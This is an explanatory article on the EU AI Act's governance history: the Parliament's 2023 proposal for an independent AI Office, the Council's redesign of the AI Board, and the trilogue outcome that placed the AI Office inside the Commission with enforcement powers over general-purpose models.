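# The European Parliament's 2023 proposal for an independent EU AI Office

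## The starting point: an advisory board chaired by the Commission

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a European Artificial Intelligence Office, based in Brussels, as part of its version of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Parliament wanted the Office to be an independent body with its own management board and executive director, but it was never created. The final AI Act, adopted in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, instead put an AI Office inside the European Commission, where it operates today. The Act also gave the Commission powers over general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks) that Parliament had not planned for its Office.

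In April 2021, the Commission originally proposed a more modest body than Parliament's AI Office. This was the European Artificial Intelligence Board ("the Board"), a committee of national authorities chaired by the Commission. Parliament later rewrote the articles on the Board to describe its Office instead.

### How an EU law comes about

Three institutions make most EU law. The Commission is the EU's executive, and with few exceptions only it can propose a law. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states' governments, then amend the proposal. It becomes law only if both adopt the same text. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), an early legal analysis of the draft, describes the process as a mixture of formal stages and "informal back-room compromise".

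The compromise happens in trilogues, closed negotiations in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission try to agree on one text. Parliament and the Council each go in with a negotiating mandate, which is their own amended version of the law. For the AI Act, the Council unanimously adopted its mandate, which it calls a "general approach", on 6 December 2022, and Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note written to prepare for one of the trilogues. A mandate is an institution's opening position and has no legal force. The Office that Parliament proposed never got further than Parliament's mandate.

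### Departments, boards and agencies

The EU has several ways of applying its laws. The table shows the usual pattern, though individual bodies depart from it.

| | Commission department | Board of national authorities | EU agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | A director-general, who answers to a commissioner | A chair, from among the members or from the Commission | A chair or executive director under the agency's own board |
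| Staff | Commission officials | Members stay on their national payrolls; another body often supplies the secretariat | Its own |
| Budget | Part of the Commission's | Usually none | Its own, from the EU budget, fees or both |
| Powers | Those that the law gives the Commission, which can include fines | Mostly advice and coordination | Those that its founding law lists, from advice up to fines |

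An agency also has legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties in its own name. It can sign contracts, employ people, and sue or be sued. A Commission department can do none of this in its own name, because it is legally part of the Commission.

Legal personality does not give a body the power to fine anyone, and a body can take part in fining companies without it. Commission departments have no legal personality, yet the Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, has legal personality under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but leaves the fining of companies to its members.

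Even when a body has legal personality, its independence depends on who appoints and dismisses its leaders, who may give them instructions and who funds it. *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), a policy brief from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, cites research in which real independence improved enforcement by competition authorities. The research found no such improvement where governments had granted independence on paper but kept some control in practice.

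Lawmakers have given two EU financial agencies all of these things. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) directly supervises credit rating agencies and trade repositories, which keep records of derivatives trades. The Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), which the EU set up in 2024, will directly supervise 40 complex cross-border financial groups. Both can bypass national regulators, run their own investigations and impose heavy fines. ESMA's chair and executive director serve five-year terms, renewable once, and can lose their posts only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. At AMLA, an executive board of the chair and five independent full-time members decides on fines. Both agencies charge fees to the firms they supervise, which makes it harder for politicians to put pressure on them through the budget. The EU's Court of Justice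 can annul their decisions and raise or lower their fines.

All of this is expensive and slow. AMLA expects to employ slightly more than 400 people, half of them on direct supervision, and Bruegel estimates that AMLA will need about four years from its founding to become fully operational.

### How much an agency may decide

EU law also limits what the Commission can delegate. In the 1950s the High Authority, the forerunner of the Commission, let outside bodies run a levy on scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill in court, and in 1958 the Court of Justice held that the High Authority had handed over too much discretion. The concern was that outside bodies would make policy choices for which the treaty held the High Authority responsible. Under the resulting Meroni doctrine, the Commission may delegate clearly defined technical tasks under close supervision, but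 not wide discretion with policy consequences.

The Court relaxed this in 2014. The United Kingdom, then a member state, had challenged an EU law that let ESMA restrict short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope that their price will fall) in emergencies, and it lost. According to Bruegel, the Court confirmed Meroni but accepted that an agency may exercise some discretion, especially where the task needs technical expertise, if objective criteria and specific conditions limit that discretion and judges can review the result. Bruegel also writes that Meroni "has been superseded", but this seems stronger than its own description of the judgment, and Bruegel is arguing for a new agency in this brief. Even so, the direction of the case law is clear enough that by 2021 the Commission could lawfully have proposed an AI agency with some power to decide, although it is harder to say which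 powers would have survived in court.

### The Board of April 2021

The *Explanatory Memorandum* to the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act describes enforcement by the member states, "building on already existing structures", with a Board at EU level so that they could cooperate. The Commission did not propose an independent AI office. This design followed from its decision to model much of the Act on EU product safety law, under which national market surveillance authorities check goods and order unsafe ones off the market.

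In the text that the European Parliament printed alongside its amendments, the Board's members are the national supervisory authorities, each represented by its head or an official of similar rank, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The Commission is not listed as a member, but it would chair the Board, convene its meetings, prepare the agenda and provide administrative and analytical support. The Board could adopt its own rules of procedure by simple majority, but only with the Commission's consent.

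The Board's job was to advise and assist the Commission. *Proposal for AI Act* (Gross, 2021), a Commission official's slide presentation to member states' delegates, lists the Board's tasks. It would collect and share expertise among member states and help make administrative practice more uniform, for instance in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. It could also issue opinions and recommendations on technical specifications, standards and guidance, including guidance on fines.

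The real powers lay with national market surveillance authorities and the Commission. A national authority could examine the data behind an AI system, and also its source code if it gave reasons and needed the code to check compliance. If it found a breach, it would order the company to fix it. If the company did not, the authority could have the system withdrawn or recalled, and would notify the Commission and the other member states, which then had three months to object. If none objected, the other member states would also act against the system. If a member state objected, or the Commission thought the measure contrary to EU law, the Commission would evaluate the case and decide within nine months of the notification. The Board has no part in this procedure as Gross described it, though one might expect a board of national authorities to settle disagreements between them.

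### What the critics said

The most detailed objections to the Board came from people who already sat on a similar one, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). In *Joint Opinion 5/2021*, published on 18 June 2021, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor complained that the Commission would have a "predominant role" because it would take part in the Board, chair it and hold a veto over its rules of procedure. They thought this incompatible with the need for a European AI body free of political influence.

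The data protection authorities also complained that the Board had no power over enforcement, although many AI systems would be in use across several countries at once, that it could not act on its own initiative, and that its legal status was unclear. They suggested that the Board might choose which national authority would enforce the law for a given AI system if the company was active in more than half of the member states. They also wanted the Board to be able to propose changes to the annexes that defined AI techniques and listed high-risk uses, and wanted the Commission to consult it before changing them.

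The Commission's draft also required national authorities to be organised in a way that safeguarded their objectivity and impartiality, but, as the EDPB and EDPS pointed out, it did not require them to be independent, and it made them report to the Commission. Data protection authorities were to supervise some police uses of AI, and to the EDPB and EDPS the reporting duty seemed incompatible with the independence that EU law already guaranteed those authorities.

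The two bodies had an interest in the outcome, since the same opinion recommends that member states appoint data protection authorities as their AI supervisors. Their legal argument is also narrower than their political one. The EU treaties require independent control over the processing of personal data, and the opinion relies on this for the AI Act's specific data protection rules, notably those on live biometric identification by police. Most of the AI Act rested instead on the treaty's internal market legal basis, and the opinion cites no treaty rule requiring the whole Board to be independent. Still, the opinion described the Commission's role accurately. The two bodies wanted a stronger board with a clearer status, but did not propose an agency with an executive director and fining powers.

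Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius worried less about the Board than about the authorities beneath it. They mention the Board when discussing the ban on "social scoring", which depended partly on whether a public authority used a person's data in an unrelated context. The draft left unclear how broad a "context" was. They wrote that the Board might have to clarify this, but that its guidance would only be advisory.

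Their main point was that product safety enforcement was poorly suited to the AI Act. Market surveillance authorities, used to work such as testing machinery, would have to look for synthetic content on social networks, assess manipulative digital practices and scrutinise automated welfare systems. The Commission had estimated that enforcement would take between 1 and 25 extra full-time staff at member-state level, which the two lawyers called "dangerously optimistic". The larger data protection authorities, by comparison, have hundreds of staff. People harmed by an AI system would also have no right to complain to the authority, so a regulator that did nothing would face little pressure from them. Making the Board more independent would not have fixed these problems by itself.

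The idea of a European AI agency predates the proposal. In *Foundations for the Future*, a paper on designing institutions to govern AI, Stix (2021) traces it to a 2017 Parliament resolution on robotics and a 2019 Parliament report on industrial policy, both of which called for an agency to supply technical, legal and ethical expertise. Stix sorts possible institutions by purpose (coordinator, analyser, developer, investigator) and classes the Board as a coordinator, a type of institution that brings together others' efforts and has no political agenda of its own.

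Stix sketches what a European agency might look like in each role and does not say which would be best. Stix argues that the choice matters because institutions are hard to change once they exist and shape whatever comes after them. On this view, a weak Board in 2021 might hold back AI regulation for a long time. But a badly designed agency would also be hard to change, which is especially worrying because Stix thinks it difficult, if not impossible, to forecast what governance AI will need. Stix guessed that an agency was "not unlikely" within ten years.

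### The Council's answer

The member states took up part of this criticism. In May 2022 France, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, circulated a redraft of the articles on the Board. Under this redraft, *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (Council of the EU, 2022), a member state representative would replace the Commission as chair, and the Commission could attend but not vote. The Board would adopt its rules of procedure by a two-thirds majority instead of a simple one, and would no longer need the Commission's consent. It could also issue opinions on its own initiative. France also wanted to add eight independent experts, two each from small companies, large companies, academia and civil society.

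This was an interim text, and the Czech presidency revised it several more times before ministers adopted the Council's position that December. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the note that put the final version before them, gives the aim as "greater autonomy" for the Board and a stronger role in governance. The Council extended the Board's tasks so that it could better support member states in applying and enforcing the law. It also required a permanent subgroup for stakeholders and two more for national authorities, one for market surveillance authorities and one for the authorities that oversee the bodies certifying AI systems. The Commission would have to set up a central pool of independent experts and designate at least one EU testing facility to give technical advice at the request of the Board or a market surveillance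 authority.

The data protection authorities had wanted a body free of political influence, and the Council's response was odd. The Commission had proposed that the heads of the supervisory authorities sit on the Board. The French draft replaced them with "one representative per Member State", and the 2024 law kept that wording, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 65* shows. Governments may well choose regulators as their representatives, but they don't have to. The Board therefore became less tied to the Commission but closer to national governments.

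Enforcement stayed with national authorities, and the Council did not turn the Board into an agency. The Council also favoured member-state control over the rules for general-purpose AI, which it added to the law. It wanted the Commission to set the detailed requirements later through implementing acts, which are secondary rules that the Commission adopts under the supervision of a committee of member states. The Council said it favoured this approach because member states would "keep the final say".

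## Parliament's design of June 2023: an independent Office with few powers of its own

While the member states were finishing their redraft of the Board, two members of the European Parliament (MEPs) proposed replacing it with an AI Office. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, were Parliament's rapporteurs on the AI Act, responsible for drafting Parliament's amendments and seeking a majority for them. They circulated the proposal around the end of October 2022 in compromise amendments, texts meant to settle differences between the political groups, according to *Highlights from the Past Week*, a newsletter from eco, a German internet industry association.

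### How the Office shrank

The first draft was more ambitious than the text that Parliament adopted the following June. According to Competition Policy International's *MEPs Push For New Office To Enforce The EU’s AI Rulebook*, which summarises reporting by the news site Euractiv, the Office would have been close to an EU agency, with legal personality and its own funding and staff. If national authorities seriously disagreed about which of them should handle a case, the Office would have had three months to issue a binding decision.

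The main objection to an AI agency was its cost. Conservative MEPs had already resisted the idea for that reason, and Competition Policy International mentions resistance from member states too. On 9 November 2022 the rapporteurs met the shadow rapporteurs, who negotiate for the political groups. According to eco, the groups broadly supported an independent Office in place of a Board chaired by the Commission. But the centre-right European People's Party, the largest group in Parliament, repeated that it did not want an agency in the strict sense, and so did part of Renew, Tudorache's own group.

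The rapporteurs do not seem to have pushed very hard for a full agency. According to Bracy, in *A look at European Parliament's AI Act negotiations*, Benifei promised "a stronger institution" than the Commission's Board but doubted that Parliament would support a "full-fledged agency". Tudorache wanted a central place in the EU to oversee the AI Act, because existing regulators were already short of people and the Act would demand deep expertise. But he asked for a reinforced board with its own secretariat, modelled on the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). It would share expertise and consult the people affected by its decisions.

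Some outsiders wanted a more powerful body. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, argued in *The case for an EU AI Agency* that AI was too opaque and moved too fast for a body that only monitored compliance. It wanted experts from the member states to take binding decisions on technical standards and regulatory sandboxes, and thought this worth the cost. It also wanted the agency to help small companies find funding. That would have suited the association's members, but a regulator that helps companies raise money may find it harder to be strict with them.

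On 24 February 2023, Parliament's rapporteurs circulated a revised text. Bertuzzi (2023), in *AI Act*, reported that they had "significantly downsized" the Office, possibly because of worries about resources, which would fit the objections raised the previous autumn. In the text that Parliament adopted, the Office could only mediate when authorities disagreed, and the earlier provision for a binding decision within three months was gone.

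In the last months of these talks, the political groups also added rules for foundation models, AI models that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament* noted in May 2023 that the Commission's 2021 proposal had not covered these models. Tudorache told the news agency that the one or two years before the AI Act took full effect would be enough to get the Office ready. AMLA may need four years, but it has to supervise companies directly.

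Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). The package also banned several uses of AI and rewrote the list of high-risk systems, so the large majority is weak evidence of enthusiasm for the Office.

### Why Parliament wanted it

An EU law opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain its purposes. They create no duties by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles. In recital 76 of its text, the European Parliament justified the Office as a way to avoid fragmentation of the single market, have the law applied consistently, protect health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, actively support the national authorities, and increase the uptake of AI. Recital 80a describes a more specific danger, that national authorities might interpret the AI Act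 differently, which would leave people better protected in one country than in another.

Parliament chose to pursue consistency first through a body that advises and persuades, rather than one that gives orders. In the last sentence of recital 76, it added that if the Office could not secure fully consistent application and efficient cross-border enforcement, "the creation of an AI agency should be considered".

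Parliament evidently did not consider the Office an agency, although it had the legal personality, management board and budget that agencies usually have. The distinction was probably political. The European People's Party could vote for an "office" after ruling out an "agency", and Tudorache could point to the European Data Protection Board, which has legal personality without being an agency in the usual sense.

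### Who would have run it

Article 56 of the European Parliament's text would have made the Office "an independent body of the Union" with legal personality, a seat in Brussels, and adequate money and staff. It would have had a management board, a secretariat under an executive director, and an advisory forum.

The management board would have had one voting member from each of the 27 member states, representing the national supervisory authority in charge of enforcing the AI Act there. The Commission, the EDPS, the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA) and its Fundamental Rights Agency would have had seats but no votes. The voting members would have elected a chair and two deputies from among themselves for four years, renewable once.

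This board would have taken the Office's strategic decisions, adopted its budget and work programme, and appointed its executive director, whose term it could extend or cut short. The director would have answered to the board and could not seek or take instructions from any government or other body, subject to the powers of the board and the EU institutions. The Office would have been accountable to Parliament and the Council, and either could call the director to a hearing. EU rules on public access to documents would have applied to the Office's files.

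Companies, civil society, trade unions and academics would have had seats on the advisory forum, with a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. The three European standards organisations would have been permanent members. The forum would have met at least four times a year and could have written opinions, but the management board would have chosen its members and would not have had to follow its advice.

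The Office would have been very independent of the Commission, which lost both the chair and the veto it would have had on the 2021 Board. It would have been less independent of the member states, because recital 76 also has them provide the Office's "strategic direction and control" through the management board.

Parliament tried to address this through the national supervisory authorities. Article 59 required them to act independently and take instructions from nobody, a safeguard that the data protection authorities had found missing in 2021. If governments respected it, the board would have consisted of 27 independent regulators, and the recital's reference to "control" by member states would have been only a poor choice of words. But Article 59 set no rules on who appoints the heads of these authorities or when a government may dismiss them, so Bruegel's warning about regulators that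 are independent only on paper applies here.

Parliament's text also gave the director neither the fixed term nor the narrow grounds for dismissal that protect ESMA's leaders. It left appointment and removal to rules of procedure that the board would write for itself. ESMA and AMLA can charge companies fees, but Articles 56 to 58 do not provide for the Office to do so.

One of the Office's tasks was to make sure that national authorities applied the AI Act effectively and consistently, but those same authorities held all the votes and could remove the director. A director who criticised several of them for doing too little would have risked being removed, and no rule on instructions would have solved that problem.

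### What it would have done

Parliament listed the Office's tasks under nineteen headings in Article 56b. Most involved advice or coordination. The Office would have helped national authorities and the Commission build expertise, partly through a European pool of experts, and encouraged cooperation between regulatory sandboxes. It could have examined questions on its own initiative, which the data protection authorities had wanted for the Board. It would also have published an annual report on how the law was working, including a review of serious incidents.

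Other articles gave the Office a say in the Commission's decisions. The Commission had to consult the Office on guidelines and on changes to the list of high-risk uses. The Office could also ask the Commission to reconsider how it had classified an AI system, and the Commission then had to publish reasons for its answer. This duty made the Office's advice harder to ignore, but the Commission could still refuse.

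In at least one procedure, the Office would have acted mostly as an intermediary. If a company believed that its AI system posed no significant risk, despite being used in an area on the high-risk list, it would have to notify the national authority, or the Office if it meant to offer the system in two or more member states. The national authority would still review the notification and have three months to object. The Office would only receive the notification and, if needed, pass on the reply.

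The most novel tasks concerned foundation models. The Office was to monitor them and hold regular talks with their developers about compliance and good practice in self-governance. National authorities could attend these talks. The Office would also have worked with the EU's benchmarking authorities to develop ways to measure what these models do. Parliament noted in recital 60h that methods for outside audits of foundation models were still under development. An enforcer would therefore have had few settled tests to apply, which gave Parliament a reason to start with these tasks.

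The Office would also have tracked "large training runs", which Parliament defined as the production of a powerful AI model with computing resources above "a very high threshold". The Office would have set this threshold in guidelines and updated it from time to time. It would have recorded the runs it knew about and reported each year on the development and spread of foundation models, with policy options for dealing with the risks.

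Leaving the number out of the law made sense, because a figure fixed in 2023 would soon have been out of date. But under Article 56b, crossing the threshold had no consequence for a developer except that the Office would record the training run. The article also referred to "known instances" and gave the Office no power to make developers disclose their runs. The law firm Clifford Chance's commentary *EU AI Act* (2023) points out that providers would have had to register their foundation models in an EU database. The Office could have learned of some runs that way, though presumably only after the training was over.

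### A model that affects 45 million people

The limits of the design are easiest to see in a cross-border case. Suppose the Spanish supervisory authority suspects a developer of breaking the rules on the data used to train a foundation model, and the suspected breach affects 45 million people in several member states.

Under Article 66a of the European Parliament's text, the Spanish authority would have to inform the Office, and could ask the authorities in the other countries concerned to start a joint investigation. The 45 million threshold is about a tenth of the EU's population, and the Digital Services Act uses the same figure to define very large online platforms. A smaller case could also qualify if it harmed people in at least two-thirds of the member states, and those states together had at least two-thirds of the EU's population.

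The Office could not start the investigation itself, and if no national authority took an interest, it had nothing to coordinate under Article 66a. The article also did not oblige the other authorities to accept Spain's request. Benifei had expected the Commission to get powers over widespread infringements when national authorities failed to act, as it has under the Digital Services Act, but Parliament's articles on enforcement included no such powers.

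If the other authorities agreed, the Office would provide "central coordination" while they kept all the powers of investigation. Authorities could demand the developer's training data, and Parliament extended the general powers of EU market surveillance law to foundation models. For high-risk AI systems, it also explicitly allowed authorities to make unannounced inspections, reverse-engineer samples and, if other checks had failed, access the trained model itself. *Key enforcement issues of the AI Act should lead EU trilogue debate*, an analysis from the American think tank Brookings, urged negotiators to accept the wider inspection powers.

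Article 59a gave the lead to the authority of the country where the infringement took place. This works for a faulty system in one hospital, but a foundation model reaches users in every member state at once, and its developer may have trained it in California. Parliament told the authorities to cooperate and seek consensus but provided no vote or deadline in case they failed. The three-month decision in the rapporteurs' first draft would have helped in such cases.

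If national authorities agreed that the developer of a foundation model had broken the law, they could fine it under national rules, up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. They would report these fines to the Office once a year. Article 71 required each authority to consider whether other authorities had already fined the company for the same infringement, so Parliament apparently expected that several might do so. The Office could help write guidelines on penalties, but it could not fine anyone or set a single penalty for the whole EU.

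Clifford Chance described the Office as having a similar role and powers to the Board it replaced, and Brookings called it an advisory and coordination body. Both descriptions seem right about enforcement, but they understate the Office's work on foundation models, which had no counterpart in the 2021 proposal. Under the final law, only the Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

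One argument for leaving the powers with national authorities was that they can work through their own courts and legal systems. Another was that an Office without powers to punish would be cheaper and raise fewer questions under the Meroni doctrine. Parliament also wanted a single authority in each country to do most of the supervision. Brookings thought this would make it easier to hire specialists and coordinate across borders, but would separate AI supervisors from the regulators who know hiring or education.

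Tudorache had based his argument on the scarcity of expertise, but this design needed experts in all 27 member states. Brookings gave reasons to doubt that they existed. Germany was struggling to hire technical staff for new data science labs in its federal ministries, and its leading master's programme in data science for public policy took 20 students a year. The pool of experts would have eased the shortage, but a small country's authority would still have had to run its own part of an investigation into one of the world's largest technology companies.

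### One decision with two owners

Article 67 is an odd exception to the Office's limited powers. It covers AI systems that comply with the law but still present a serious risk, for example to people's health or to democracy. A national authority could order the company to remove the risk, and the Commission would then evaluate the order in consultation with the Office. Under the European Parliament's paragraph 4, the Office "shall decide whether the measure is justified or not", but under paragraph 5 the Commission communicates "its decision" to the authorities and the company.

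Read literally, paragraph 4 would have given the Office its only clear power to rule on a national authority's actions. But paragraph 5 suggests that the decision still belonged to the Commission and that the article had been only partly edited. Article 66 left the equivalent decision on systems that broke the law with the Commission, though Parliament cut the deadline from nine months to three. The June text still sent the two kinds of case to different bodies, an inconsistency that Bertuzzi had noticed in February and attributed to political negotiations.

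It was also a strange power to delegate, because whether a lawful AI system is too dangerous for democracy is far from a narrow technical question. If the Office was to decide, a company would have had a reasonable argument under the Meroni doctrine that Parliament had delegated too much discretion.

### The promised review

Parliament's text left open whether the Office would need to be strengthened. Article 84 required the Commission to evaluate, two years after the AI Act began to apply, whether the Office had enough powers for its tasks and whether to "upgrade" it with more enforcement powers and more resources. Five years after the Act began to apply, the Commission had to assess enforcement as a whole and, where appropriate, propose changes, including an EU agency if one was needed to fix any shortcomings.

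Under Parliament's text, most of the law would apply two years after it entered into force. The evaluation of the Office would therefore have come about four years after entry into force, and the assessment of whether to create an agency after about seven. Both are long periods in AI, and Parliament left both judgments to the Commission, which had not wanted an independent office.

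## The trilogues and the final law: an Office inside the Commission

The trilogues began on 14 June 2023, straight after Parliament's vote, but for four months the negotiators hardly discussed who would enforce the AI Act. In July and again in late September, the Council of the EU listed governance among the political issues to settle later. The meetings of 18 July and 2–3 October dealt with other matters, such as support for innovation and which AI systems count as high-risk.

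Parliament wanted an independent Office, and the Council wanted a Board of member state representatives. Both proposals would have left investigations and fines to national authorities. The final law has the Commission police AI developers itself, which neither Parliament nor the Council had asked for.

### How the Office moved into the Commission

Spain held the presidency of the Council of the EU in the second half of 2023. On 17 October it sent the member states' ambassadors a Council note that appears to be the earliest document to put the AI Office inside the Commission. Officials had worked out the proposal "at technical level", so the idea may have come from someone other than Spain, perhaps the Commission, which took part in the talks.

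The presidency wanted all developers of foundation models to document and evaluate them. Developers of "very capable" models would also have to let vetted outsiders attack the models to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce systemic risks, for example to public health or democracy. National market surveillance could continue for ordinary AI systems, but the presidency thought foundation models were so complex that the EU should gather its expertise in one place.

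This Office would have been much more powerful than Parliament's. It could have demanded documents, organised compliance checks, investigated after alerts and, as a last resort, suspended a model. The Commission would have hosted it "administratively", but the presidency wanted to present it as "a self-standing organisation" with its own online presence. The Board, which Parliament had wanted to replace, would have stayed.

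The negotiators discussed the plan at the trilogue of 24 October. Shortly before the meeting, one of Parliament's rapporteurs had named governance as one of three remaining obstacles (Fleming-Jones, *EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues*, 2023). The Council of the EU recorded that the meeting ended without a deal on the plan. Funding was one point of dispute. Spain had suggested levies on the most capable models and the most widely used systems to pay for extra staff, but Parliament's negotiators opposed financing the Office through a management fee (Morgan Lewis, *European trilogue session on EU AI Act concludes with questions remaining*, 2023).

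In recommendations published the same day, the European Data Protection Supervisor still assumed that the Office would have a management board. It asked for a vote on that board, supported centralised enforcement, and offered to run the Office's secretariat, as it already did for the European Data Protection Board (EDPS, 2023). It got centralised enforcement but not the vote or the secretariat.

On 7 November Spain changed its position again, proposing that the Commission have exclusive powers to investigate and enforce certain obligations on foundation models, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). In October the presidency had described enforcement as a task of the Office.

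By then the rules on foundation models were also at risk. After the October trilogue, negotiators had seemed close to a deal with stricter obligations for the most powerful models, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). But France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead of binding rules, which would have left a central enforcer with little to enforce. On 21 November, MEPs discussed a compromise with both an Office and a Board. IAPP's *European Parliament tackles governance angle of proposed AI Act* (2023), a short summary from a privacy professionals' association, describes an Office that would oversee enforcement while EU countries carried out its tasks.

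A week later, in a Council of the EU note of 28 November, the presidency circulated draft articles. It made the new governance structure conditional on governments accepting rules for "general-purpose AI models", the term that had replaced "foundation models". Many of the articles referred to "the European [Commission/AI Office]". The drafters had apparently not settled which name to use, though the Office would be part of the Commission either way.

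EU governments approved a revised negotiating mandate on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council confident of reaching an agreement*, and the last trilogue opened on 6 December. The first session lasted 22 hours and produced a provisional deal on foundation models. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* describes the deal as close to a Commission proposal that fell between Spain's tiered approach and the codes of conduct favoured by France, Germany and Italy. Negotiators agreed on the whole law on the night of 8 to 9 December.

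### What Parliament got

Parliament lost the independent body, its management board and its executive director. It kept the name "AI Office" and gained a central enforcer for general-purpose models, which its own text had lacked. The presidency took the advisory forum from Parliament's text and the articles on the Board from the Council's. Parliament also kept its demand for a later review of the Office and of the need for an agency.

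Parliament also gained some control over future changes. In the November draft, the Commission would have updated the computing threshold for the most powerful models through implementing acts, which a committee of member states supervises. Parliament preferred delegated acts, which it can block. The presidency meant to insist on implementing acts but admitted that it might have to give way in some cases. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) shows that the final law uses delegated acts for the threshold.

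In January 2024 Commission officials told member states that the Office would also have a new budget line "following EP and Council joint statement", according to the Council of the EU's *Next steps for the AI Office* (2024). It is unclear whether Parliament explicitly traded its independent Office for any of this, and the presidency's November note does not describe such a trade.

### Why the Commission and not an agency

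The need for a central enforcer is the best-documented reason, since the presidency gave it in both October and November. Parliament already had rules for foundation models in June, so *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)* (Ho-Dac, 2024) simplifies slightly in saying that lawmakers added the category of general-purpose models at the end of the negotiations, under pressure from the sudden spread of generative AI. But Parliament was content to let national authorities enforce its rules. The Council moved towards rules for the models themselves in the autumn, and the presidency did not want 27 countries enforcing them separately.

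That explains why enforcement moved to the EU level, but an agency could also have done the job. In October the presidency argued that hosting the Office in the Commission would avoid the cost of setting up a new entity. It said the Office could also use existing Commission resources, such as the EU's supercomputing programme and the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which helps the Commission enforce rules on online platforms.

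Sharing an administration saves on buildings and payroll departments, but the cost argument has limits because the Office would need specialists wherever it sat. The Commission estimated that it would need 100 staff. Fees from AI companies could have paid for an agency, as fees help to pay for AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, but Parliament's own negotiators had objected to a fee.

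Governments' dislike of new agencies probably played a part, though almost the only direct evidence is the earlier resistance that Competition Policy International mentioned. But governments cannot have opposed central enforcement as such, because they gave the Commission exclusive powers. They also agreed to create AMLA at around the same time.

An agency might also have come too late for the rules on general-purpose models, which were due to apply one year after the AI Act entered into force. It would not have been fully ready by then if it had taken as long to set up as AMLA. The Meroni doctrine, which limits the discretionary powers EU agencies can be given, may have been another obstacle, since deciding whether to pull a model off the market because of a systemic risk takes a lot of judgment. Both reasons are inferences, because the presidency mentioned neither when it set out its case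 for the Commission in October. The shortage of time seems the more serious obstacle, because AMLA's power to fine banks shows that lawmakers could design an agency to comply with Meroni when they wanted one.

The most likely explanation is that the rules on general-purpose models created a need for a central enforcer, and the Commission was the only existing candidate.

### An Office created by decision

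The Commission set up the Office before the AI Act became law. Its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* took effect on 21 February, and the Act entered into force on 1 August. The Commission said it acted early so that it could start preparing for the Act as soon as possible.

While the Commission was drafting the decision, it was unclear whether the Office would have its own political objectives or extend the unit already responsible for the AI Act, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission to establish European AI Office for EU AI Act enforcement*. In the final decision, the Commission made the Office part of its department for digital policy, DG CNECT, and subject to that department's annual management plan. The Office's officials would come from DG CNECT, and the Digital Europe Programme, an EU funding scheme, would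 cover its operating costs. The decision also tasks the Office with promoting AI, for instance by supporting start-ups and the faster roll-out of trustworthy systems. Parliament's Office would have had a similar mix of duties, but no power to investigate the companies it encouraged.

Article 3(47) of the Act defines the AI Office as "the Commission's function" of helping to implement, monitor and supervise the rules on AI. It adds that any reference to the AI Office means the Commission, so the Office is legally no longer the self-standing organisation of October. Under Article 64, the Commission develops the EU's expertise in AI through the Office, and member states must facilitate its work.

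Article 88 requires the Commission to entrust its enforcement tasks to the Office, but "without prejudice to the powers of organisation of the Commission". The Commission could therefore restructure the Office, or move it to another department, by amending its own decision. The EU would have had to change the law to do the same to the Office Parliament proposed.

Novelli and colleagues point out that the Office cannot issue binding decisions. It prepares them for the Commission, and outsiders may not be able to see how its advice shaped the result, which could make a decision harder to challenge. They also note that the Act requires member states to give their authorities adequate money and staff, but contains no such guarantee for the AI Office. Parliament's text included one. Novelli and colleagues prefer a hybrid, in which a Commission department shares the work with one or more agencies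 at arm's length.

### From information request to fine

The Spanish authority in the earlier example suspects a developer of breaking the rules on a model's training data. Under Parliament's text, it could have sought a joint investigation with other countries. Article 88 of the final Act makes the Commission the sole enforcer of the rules on general-purpose models, so the authority can only ask the Commission to use its powers and cannot compel it to act.

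But the Commission can open a case itself without waiting for a national authority, or act on an alert from its scientific panel. A company that builds its own product on a general-purpose model can complain under Article 89. The October plan had included complaints from citizens, but the Act gives ordinary users no equivalent right against the model's developer.

1. **Information.** Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. The request must give the legal basis, the purpose, a deadline and the fines for wrong or misleading answers.
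2. **Evaluation.** If the documents are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission test the model after consulting the Board. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing.
3. **Corrective measures.** Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to comply with the rules or reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case.
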